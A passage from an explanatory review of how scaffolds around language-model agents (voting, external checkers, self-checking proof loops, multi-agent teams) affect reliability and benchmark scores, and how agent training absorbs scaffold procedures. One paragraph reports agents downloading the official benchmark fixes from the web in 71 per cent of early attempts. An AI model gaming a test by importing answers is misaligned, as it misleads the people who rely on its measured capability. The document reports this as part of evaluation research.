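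The timing of the check matters too. With a 1 per cent error rate and a perfect check after every step, the scaffold can retry a failed step immediately, and a job of 1,000 steps takes about 1,010 calls on average. If the only check comes at the end, the scaffold has to restart the whole job after each failure, which takes about 23,000 full runs on average, or 23 million calls.

### A million moves without an error

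In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined voting with very small steps to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models working alone rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

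Each call to the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, produced a single move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a complete strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the scaffold passed only these on to the next call.

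For each move, the scaffold collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle is solved correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, raising *k* by one makes a wrong result about 1,000 times rarer. The margin *k* therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, and the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. Larger steps would cost far more, because two long answers rarely match exactly. With 99 per cent accuracy on each move and 1,000 moves per call, the cost per move would rise more than 10,000-fold.

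The system solved the puzzle without error using *k* = 3, which required at least 3.1 million calls. Meyerson and colleagues chose a small model because, at this scale, the price of a reliable move mattered more than general ability. This choice saved them thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they nearly were. In two trial runs on 10,000 sample moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, though, one move needed 18 votes. Very long or badly formatted replies were more likely to be wrong, so the scaffold discarded them before the vote. The same filter rejected any position that did not contain each disk exactly once, so the software itself checked a little of the puzzle's logic.

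Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, and the model proposed the moves and voted on them. This is a composed gain with a small imported part. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a known plan, and did not test whether it can find one.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to decide for itself how to split up multiplication problems, and it voted on the splits as well as the answers. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95 per cent of the products of two six-digit numbers. Here the weights supplied the decomposition too, although the model had presumably seen many explanations of long multiplication in training.

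### A puzzle of 195 moves that voting cannot solve

The same method can fail on a far shorter task. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of *n* coloured pieces must swap places along a single row. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. Again, the prompt contained a winning strategy, and the model made one move per call. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that OpenAI's o4-mini solved.

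| Method | 143 moves | 168 moves | 195 moves | Tokens per 195-move puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 million |
| With voting (*k* = 3) | 76 | 16 | 0 | 1.5 million |
| With lookahead | 100 | 56 | 76 | 7.0 million |

Voting failed because the errors clustered on a few moves. o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but on some it was wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped a piece when copying out a long row of identical letters. On those moves, adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win.

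The lookahead method collects a batch of votes and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the scaffold prompts the model to write out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and takes a vote on the disputed move implied by these longer answers. A different starting point can make a hard move easy. On one 255-move puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started there, 74 per cent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. This is also a composed gain, since the correct move was within the model's abilities and the scaffold reached it by changing the starting point.

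Pushkin and Abbé suspect that a simpler change, giving each piece its own number, would prevent many of the copying errors. If so, a person who understood the failure could do more by adding a few characters than the scaffold does with millions of tokens.

### Errors that voters share

A model's average accuracy per step, *p*, can be high even if the model is always wrong on certain steps. Suppose it has a 1 per cent error rate, and nine-tenths of its errors are random, but the rest come from the one step in 1,000 that it always gets wrong. Voting can remove only the random errors, however many votes are taken. A job of 100 steps can then succeed at most 90 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 steps at most 37 per cent.

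*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority falls only to the probability that circumstances push the voters' accuracy below one half. Even milder correlation limits how much extra votes help. If any two voters' errors have correlation *γ*, then *n* voters are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*) independent ones. At *γ* = 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten.

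Combining answers from different models may not correct many errors, because the models often make the same ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors when they estimated unfamiliar quantities, so 30 estimates from different models were worth fewer than two independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5 per cent. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so a checker that always recognised the correct answer would have raised the score to that level.

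*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. On Checkers Jumping, however, different models had trouble with different moves, so a vote among a mix of models might work well there. A scaffold's designer would have to measure how much the models' errors overlap on a given task before relying on a vote.

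### Checkers from outside the model

There is no reason to expect a program that checks plans against fixed rules to make the same mistakes as a language model. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes building agents around such programs. The language model guesses a plan, and a set of checkers looks for faults. The scaffold combines the faults they find into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until every essential checker accepts the plan. If the checkers are sound, meaning they never accept a plan that breaks the rules they encode, the whole system never accepts such a plan either.

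The checker for Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, was VAL, an existing program that simulates a plan against a formal description of the possible actions. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the system solved 82 per cent of the puzzles. GPT-4 on its own had solved about 35 per cent of a set of 600. In a similar test involving deliveries, the system reached 70 per cent. But it solved only about 10 per cent of a version of Blocksworld with the blocks and actions renamed, because the model hardly ever proposed a plan that worked and the checker couldn't supply one.

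The gain comes largely from outside the model. The checker came from earlier research on planning, and for each new kind of problem somebody has to describe what every action requires and changes. Kambhampati and colleagues want language models to draft these descriptions and human experts to correct them. In a test on travel planning, a model also helped to list the necessary checks and wrote working code for several of them. With these checks, GPT-3.5 satisfied all the constraints about six times as often as with the best earlier prompting methods, which had succeeded only 0.7 per cent of the time.

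A conventional planner that can solve the problem alone usually does so with far less compute. Combining a model with a checker is most useful when people can state what a good plan must satisfy but have no program that finds one. The scaffold's advantage on Blocksworld ended when o1-preview solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles without a checker.

### A model that checks its own proofs

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models could not check their own work. GPT-4 was asked to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. Letting it criticise its own answers lowered its score, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring.

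A year later, the same arrangement worked on much harder problems. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which each answer must be a complete proof. The model drafts a solution and then improves it. A second prompt instructs the same model to act as a strict examiner and list every critical error and every gap in the argument, without fixing any. The model can then remove false complaints from the list before revising the proof. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes the examination five times, and stops if serious faults keep appearing.

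The loop solved five of the six problems from 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the model and no web search or other tools. The three models had previously scored 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 per cent when MathArena, an independent project that tests models on mathematics contests, let each write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best. In the first experiments with the loop, Gemini got a hint on two of the problems, such as to try mathematical induction, but later solved both without one, using more computation. MathArena also ran the loop on a 2025 contest for university students, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7 to 94.5 per cent. This is stronger evidence, because outsiders ran the test and the contest took place after Huang and Yang had published their code.

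Huang and Yang designed the steps and wrote the prompts, but the model found every proof and every fault. They describe the result as converting "latent capabilities" into rigorous proofs. Strictly, it is a composed gain, since one call was not enough. Gemini nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, so part of the benefit probably came from having more tokens to reason with. Huang and Yang also repeated the whole procedure without fixing the number of runs, so the comparison with MathArena's 32 drafts does not control for compute.

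Self-checking helped here and not with GPT-4 because the models had improved, and perhaps also because it is easier to find a fault in a written proof than to find the proof. Huang and Yang report that the examiner seldom missed a critical error, but they base this on long use and did not measure it. All three models failed on the sixth problem, where, as with the renamed blocks, the model lacked the right idea and criticism was not enough.

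### When agents check one another

Many scaffolds divide work among several agents that exchange messages, in the hope that one will notice another's mistakes, but this also creates new ways to fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven such systems in 2025 and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a smaller set of over 200 records, about 42 per cent of the failures came from poor specification, such as ambiguous prompts or badly defined roles, 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes, and 21 per cent from inadequate checking. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), describing the study's first version, reports that clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem. Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models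 would not be enough.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. The teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent, because its members could research company filings, news and operations in parallel. On crafting tasks from Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. One agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A team wasted effort by assigning the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which all of them could already see, to another.

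Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a coordinator. These figures estimate, from the text of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Once the study allowed for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, error amplification had no significant effect on success. The scaffold also joined the independent agents' answers together without a vote or a checker, so the result shows the effect of working without error correction and is not evidence against voting.

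Research from 2026 gives more reason to doubt that discussion between agents corrects errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that a small error planted in the first agent's instructions passed from one agent to the next along the chain. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view on one team. On another team, the later agents gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Discussion may work even less well among larger models. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that they reached almost total agreement and corrected very little, apparently because they write more persuasive arguments, while small models stayed more independent.

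Agents in a team recover from some mistakes, but often without their teammates' help. In the runs *MASIF* (2026) examined, the agent that made an error repaired it at once in 20 per cent of cases and found a way around it in another 14 per cent. A scaffold can also improve teamwork by telling agents how to work together. In a cooperative cooking game, *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* found that larger models cooperated better than smaller ones when the prompt explained how to collaborate, but that this pattern did not hold without the explanation.

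### Which tasks allow repair

A scaffold corrects errors most reliably when a program can check whether each step is correct. Mathematical proofs written in the formal language Lean are the clearest case, because the proof checker accepts only valid steps. Puzzles with fixed rules are similar. Software can be checked only partly, because tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, and an agent that writes its own tests may repeat its misunderstanding in them.

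A program can check only part of the work in many jobs. It can check that a holiday stays within its budget and that the flights connect, but not that the traveller will enjoy it. There is usually no agreed test for essays, business strategies or the choice of a research project. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that, without such a test, it is hard to know whether a model's criticism of its own writing improved anything. Voting is a poor substitute because the votes may all reflect the same bad taste or false belief.

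The scaffold also has to check some actions before carrying them out, because a coding agent can undo a faulty edit but not a payment or a leaked password. Voting on small steps requires someone to divide the problem into those steps first, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether every important problem can be divided that finely.

The share of errors that a scaffold can repair therefore depends heavily on the task. With a sound checker and retries that take little compute, a model that is usually wrong can still produce reliable work, provided it is sometimes right. Without a checker, the scaffold can rely only on the model's own judgement, so better results will mostly have to come from a better model.

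## How much of measured performance comes from the scaffold

An agent's published score depends on both its model and its scaffold. To separate their contributions, researchers run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. In 2026, some concluded that the scaffold matters more than the model, and others that it hardly matters. They disagree partly because they compared different models and scaffolds, and partly because they calculated the scaffold's share differently.

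### Dividing the variance

Suppose models A and B take the same test in two scaffolds and get these scores:

| | Plain scaffold | Better scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Average | 50 | 70 | 60 |

A model's effect is its average score minus the overall average of 60, which gives +5 for A and −5 for B. The scaffolds' effects, calculated the same way, are −10 for the plain one and +10 for the better one. If these effects simply added up, A would score 60 + 5 − 10 = 55 in the plain scaffold, but it scores 60. The extra 5 points are the interaction, the part of a score that depends on how well a particular model and scaffold work together. There is an interaction here because the better scaffold raises B's score by 30 points and A's by only 10.

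In symbols, the score of model *m* in scaffold *s* is

*y*ₘₛ = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₛ + *γ*ₘₛ,

where *μ* is the overall average, *α*ₘ the model's effect, *β*ₛ the scaffold's effect and *γ*ₘₛ the interaction. To find each part's share of the variance, we square the effects and add them up over all four scores. This gives 100 for the models, 400 for the scaffolds and 100 for the interaction, so the scaffold's share is 400/600, or 67 per cent.

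If B is replaced with a weaker model that scores 10 in the plain scaffold and 20 in the better one, the models' effects become ±25, the scaffolds' effects become ±5, and the interaction disappears. The squares add up to 2,500 for the models and 100 for the scaffolds, so the scaffold's share falls to 4 per cent, although A gains as much from the better scaffold as before. The share falls mainly because the gap between the models is wider. The new model also gains less than B did, but a model that scored 5 and 35 would gain 30 points, just like B, and the scaffold's share would still be only 16 per cent.

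The share of variance in scores attributed to the scaffold depends on which models and scaffolds are tested. It will be large if the models have similar ability or one of the scaffolds is very poor, and small if the models differ widely.

### Large effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often matters more than the model when tasks are long and the models are about equally good. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Unlike their plainest scaffold, their fullest one could retry a failed tool call, shorten a long record, check each step and return to an earlier state. Switching from the plainest to the fullest raised the models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a scaffold changed scores by at most 5 points. But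 they had chosen these models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, which left little room for differences between models, and they don't claim that the same ratio would hold elsewhere.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. Each model ran in three scaffolds: ReAct, one that had it write a plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Opus scored 56 per cent in ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 percentage points. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 4 to 6 points between scaffolds.

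The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor instead. In Starace's statistical model, the planning scaffolds raised Opus's odds of success by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6. Most of the 28-point gap is therefore between ReAct and the two planning scaffolds, and because their tools differed too, we can't tell how much of it comes from planning. Comparing the two planning scaffolds with each other is cleaner, and the result depends on the model. Gemini did 11 points better on the harder questions when it planned first and then carried out the plan. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, got only 23 per cent of the easier questions right that way, well below its scores in the other two scaffolds.

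The size of the gap also depends on how spoiled runs are counted. Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty were incomplete, mostly because of an error in Anthropic's service. The 28-point gap excludes the runs this error spoiled, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points. Starace had also switched off the models' reasoning to limit costs. A scaffold that makes a model plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the gap might shrink with reasoning switched on.

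Gundlach and colleagues took their data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of agent tests. They first predicted accuracy from the test and the price of the run, which explained about 52 per cent of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did. But most of the specialised scaffolds ran on only one test, so it is hard to separate their effect from the test's. Nearly all the comparisons were with a single general-purpose scaffold, which makes the model write Python code for every action. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a different baseline would have changed the results. Adjusting for price may also hide part of the model's contribution, since better models usually cost more.

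*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same leaderboard, pooled the outcomes of nearly 30,000 individual runs across nine tests. It found about even odds that scores vary more across models than across scaffolds, so it did not confirm that scaffolds matter more.

### Small effects

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest figure for the scaffold's contribution. The study ran three openly available models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The task explained 32 per cent of the variance, the model 2.7 per cent, the scaffold 0.3 per cent and the interaction 0.4 per cent. The remaining 65 per cent came from differences between attempts that none of these factors explains.

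These are shares of the variance in single outcomes, where each attempt either succeeds or fails. Most of that variance comes from task difficulty and luck, which largely average out over 642 tasks. Of the variance that remains without them, the model accounts for 80 per cent, the scaffold for 9 and the interaction for 11. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved between 95 and 98 per cent of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could hardly have helped them. Inkling had more room to improve. It solved 84 per cent of the tasks in a scaffold called Pi and 92 per cent in OpenCode. Of the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. An effect that accounts for 0.3 per cent of the variance can therefore include a difference that matters a great deal to anyone using Inkling.

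In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial scaffolds lengthen a model's 50 per cent time horizon. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and in ReAct. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold in which one model call suggests a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate them. To allow for chance, METR resampled the results many times and compared the horizons each time. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, almost exactly the half expected if the two scaffolds performed equally. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5 per cent.

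METR checked whether the commercial scaffolds were failing for trivial reasons. It read the records of tasks where they did unusually badly and found some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of an extra space or line break. It also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the time horizon. But companies build these products mainly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do further work, although there was no user to respond. Time horizons also have wide margins of error, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

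Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of changing the scaffold with that of rerunning the same agent. They used seven models and three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold that SWE-bench uses. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks in a typical comparison, and so did rerunning the same agent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

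They also found two large exceptions, both involving OpenCode. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds on the larger set when run with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard set when run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Anyone who had tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how it performs with the other.

Without reruns, luck is easy to mistake for a scaffold effect. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Chance has a larger effect in small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on simulated customer service by 27 points, but each score came from only 15 tasks. The difference was therefore four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two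 of them.

### Why the estimates differ

The table applies the method from the worked example to average scores from three of these experiments. For Liu and Han, it uses the four models they ran on the larger set of tasks. Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

| Experiment | Gap between models (points) | Gap between scaffolds (points) | Model's share (%) | Scaffold's share (%) | Interaction (%) |
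|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.8 | 10.0 | 3 | 88 | 9 |
| Dan and colleagues | 8.5 | 3.0 | 80 | 9 | 11 |
| Liu and Han | 24.8 | 3.2 | 94 | 2 | 4 |

Zhang and colleagues compared nearly equal models and included a deliberately bare scaffold. Liu and Han compared models ranging from a small open one to Claude Opus 5.5, all in scaffolds that programmers use. The gap in points between scaffolds was almost the same in both studies, but the scaffold's share was about four times as large for Zhang and colleagues because their models were closer in performance. The gap in points is more useful than the share for someone choosing a scaffold.

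How much the scaffold matters also depends on the type of task. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five openly available models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average over four types of task, the model explained 58 per cent of the variance in performance, the scaffold 12, the interaction between them 12 and differences between repeated runs 18. The scaffold's share rose to 25 per cent, or 40 with the interaction, when the agent had to find a fact in a patient history too long for the context window. The scaffold probably has more influence there because it helps determine which parts of the history the model sees.

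The problem in the worked example also occurs in the same experiment. For the patient histories, Wang and colleagues divided the average variance between scaffolds by the average variance between models. The ratio was 0.64 with all five models, which suggests that the model matters more than the scaffold, but 1.45 with only their three main models, which suggests the opposite.

### Broken, good and elaborate scaffolds

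Some of the largest gaps between scaffolds arise because one of them is faulty. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B seem to have a similar cause. The model's replies sometimes exceeded the limit on output length, and OpenCode did not let the model continue. Gaps like these measure the damage done by a fault, and fixing the fault restores an ability the model already had.

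A good scaffold presents tools in a form that the model uses correctly. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. In one version, the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a separate command. Qwen3.6 found tools this way but then tried to call them directly by name, and the scaffold rejected the calls. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on medical calculations, and the runs used three times as many tokens for the same score. Hermes, a public scaffold, also hides tools behind a search. When Wang and colleagues turned that feature off, Qwen3.6's score on 12 browser tasks rose from 0.17 to 0.50.

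An elaborate scaffold is not necessarily better than a simple one that works. Claude Code adds long instructions and special file tools, and automatically shortens the record, yet in Liu and Han's experiment it did no better on average than mini-SWE-agent. Guo and colleagues also find that a scaffold's complexity does not predict its results. In the scores they collected for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, mini-SWE-agent reached 76.8 per cent and OpenHands, a full framework, reached 77.6. Liu and Han also cite a study that held the model fixed across 35 successive releases of one scaffold and found no significant improvement, although token use nearly doubled.

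Extra scaffold features can help a great deal when a task needs them. Wang and colleagues limited each prompt to about 65,000 tokens and stopped their scaffold from summarising old text. In the browser tasks, the record exceeded the limit in 67 of Qwen3.6's 72 runs, and the model's score fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. But with the models' normal context windows, the product scaffolds summarised old text in only 2 to 5 per cent of runs.

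Removing the displayed plan cut GPT-OSS-120B's typical browser run from about 176 turns to 63 and its score to almost zero, but did not change Qwen3.6's score. The plan seems to have mainly kept GPT-OSS-120B from stopping early.

### Cost and rank

Scaffolds often affect cost more than performance. In the strongest cases that Gundlach and colleagues found, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of the general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the switch saves as much as roughly two years of falling prices. The savings may be smaller on other tasks, because a specialised scaffold can be overfitted to its benchmark.

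Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose scaffold solved 48 per cent of the tasks and OpenCode solved 50 per cent, but Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million. Both took a similar number of turns, so most of the difference must come from how much text they sent on each turn or how they counted tokens. The difference in cost is probably less than fortyfold, because providers usually charge less for repeated text, which Vats and Golev counted in full. Liu and Han, using list prices and a different set of scaffolds, found that the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10 per cent more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

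More structured scaffolds can make fewer tool calls. In Starace's experiment, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls on each of the harder questions, compared with about 9 for the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater, and 6 for the one that planned first. Part of this difference may come from ReAct's browser, which can take several calls to find what one web search returns.

Changing the scaffold can also reorder a leaderboard, because scaffolds suit some models better than others. Gundlach and colleagues compared the rankings of models on GAIA in two scaffolds and found that any two models had only a 58 per cent chance of keeping their order, compared with 50 per cent under random shuffling. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs of models changed places in six of nine comparisons, although the models were so close in performance that this could easily have happened by chance.

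Hardy and colleagues measured the reliability of such rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the order reflects only lasting differences. Across the nine tests, rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, because every new task would use the same few scaffolds. A company can therefore use a leaderboard to choose which agent to buy, even when the leaderboard is a poor guide to which model is best.

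### Does a large effect mean added capability?

A scaffold can raise a score by getting the model to finish. Wang and colleagues tested five models on two types of task, measuring how often each scaffold produced an answer and how good the answers were on questions that every scaffold had answered. In nine of the ten model-task pairs, the scaffolds differed more in how often they answered than in the quality of their answers. Quality differed by 0.02 to 0.06 in eight pairs, while the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 0.54. Questions that every scaffold answered may be easier than the rest, so these figures could understate the differences in quality. Still, much of the better scaffolds' advantage seems to be an elicited gain, since the models could already work out the answers when they got as far as giving one.

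Extra computation can also look like new ability. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed one instruction in an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The new instruction encouraged the model to stop and report when it had difficulties. The scaffold then reminded it of the goal and told it to continue. Average scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, without any new facts or tools. The runs also cost more, and Rodionov could not determine whether the gains came from better use of information or more time spent thinking.

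In another experiment, Rodionov's scaffold restarted lost games instead of leaving that to the model. This closed between 34 and 60 per cent of the gap to a scaffold designed for these games. The model already had the rule for when to restart, so the scaffold added no knowledge, but it applied the rule more reliably.

A gain can even come from copying. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and those using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71 per cent of attempts. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked the web. Otherwise, a scaffold with a good web tool might have scored higher than one without by importing the fix, even if it made agents no better at repairing software.

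These experiments compare one scaffold with another, and every scaffold in them includes the basic loop, without which a model could not open a file. Most of what a scaffold contributes may already be present in a loop of 100 lines, so small differences in performance between scaffolds don't prove that scaffolds only expose what the weights contain.

Agents with equal total scores can also differ in which tasks they solve. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84 per cent probability that success on particular tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. Liu and Han did not find that their three coding scaffolds specialised in different tasks, because the tasks that only one scaffold solved in the first run were not the ones it alone solved in the next.

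A better test of added capability would give the model many attempts at each task in a minimal scaffold, with the same tools and total computation as a richer scaffold. If the model never solved a task in the minimal scaffold but regularly solved it in the richer one, the gain would be a composed one. Most of these experiments ran each task only one to three times, too few to distinguish tasks a model seldom solves from tasks it cannot solve.

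## Whether scaffolding gains shrink as models are trained to be agents

In March 2024, METR compared how much OpenAI's training had improved an agent with how much METR could improve it with better scaffolds. It tested three versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or copying a simple web game. Each version ran in a basic scaffold with only a shell and Python. The version trained only to predict text scored 5 per cent, while the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, scored 30 per cent.

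METR then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. The model also proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The score rose to 38 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has trained a model competently as an agent, it is hard to make it much more capable from outside. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw version, so the gap of about 25 points probably overstates the effect of training.

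Developers have since trained models much more heavily to work as agents. Some researchers expect this training to teach models to do what scaffolds used to do for them, so that each generation gains less from elaborate scaffolds. They often connect this to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods using growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. A scaffold with a hand-written plan relies on such knowledge. However, Sutton gave learning and search as his two examples of general methods, so his argument does not count against a scaffold that uses more computation for search.

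### How a procedure gets into the weights

In agentic post-training, a model practises multi-step tasks with tools after it has learned to predict text. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a typical set-up. In each round of training, the model attempts 16 software problems 64 times each inside the public scaffold OpenHands. On every attempt, it looks for the bug, proposes a fix and runs the tests, and the training program rewards it based on the results.

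A common rule for turning rewards into training compares attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its weight is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*,

where *r̄* is the average reward for that task and *σ* is the standard deviation. Suppose 16 of 64 attempts succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Each success then has a weight of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to label the useful steps. If successful attempts more often include rerunning the tests after an edit, reading an error before trying again, and stopping when the tests pass, these steps gradually become habits. A scaffold no longer has to prompt for them.

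Nemotron's developers also trained the model to repair code without an agent loop, and this improved its results inside agent scaffolds too. Some of what looks like learned skill at acting as an agent may therefore be better programming ability.

The model learns nothing from the rule when every attempt fails, because all the rewards are equal. A temporary scaffold can help. In *PATS*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) put written tips into the prompt during training, based on the model's recent successes and failures. The system added tips for tasks that the model usually failed, trimmed them as the model improved, and removed them all at the end.

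Shi and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. After training with the tips, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 80.7 per cent of the time without them and 79.0 per cent with them, so it no longer needed them. The same model trained without the tips reached 73.6 per cent. Absorbing the tips took time, though. In a smaller experiment that stopped after 50 training steps, restoring them still raised success from 23 to 34 per cent.

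*SkillScaffold* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On tasks where all of a model's unaided attempts had failed, adding selected tips raised success by 21 points, although further attempts without tips would probably have produced a few successes too. Later in training, the model did better without tips on tasks where they had earlier helped.

### Taking the scaffold away in layers

Tips are a small part of a scaffold. In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) tried to train larger parts into the weights, using questions about how a software project works. Their full scaffold had four layers. The first supplied tools for searching and reading the code, and the second kept a record of progress and flagged repetition. The third led the model through fixed steps (locate, read, connect, answer), and the fourth checked draft answers and could send them back.

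The training examples came from successful runs by GPT-5.5. Yang and colleagues rewrote them so that the smaller model had to make the scaffold's decisions itself, such as whether it had enough evidence to answer. They then added examples from weaker and weaker scaffolds. The table gives scores out of 100 on one of their two tests, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

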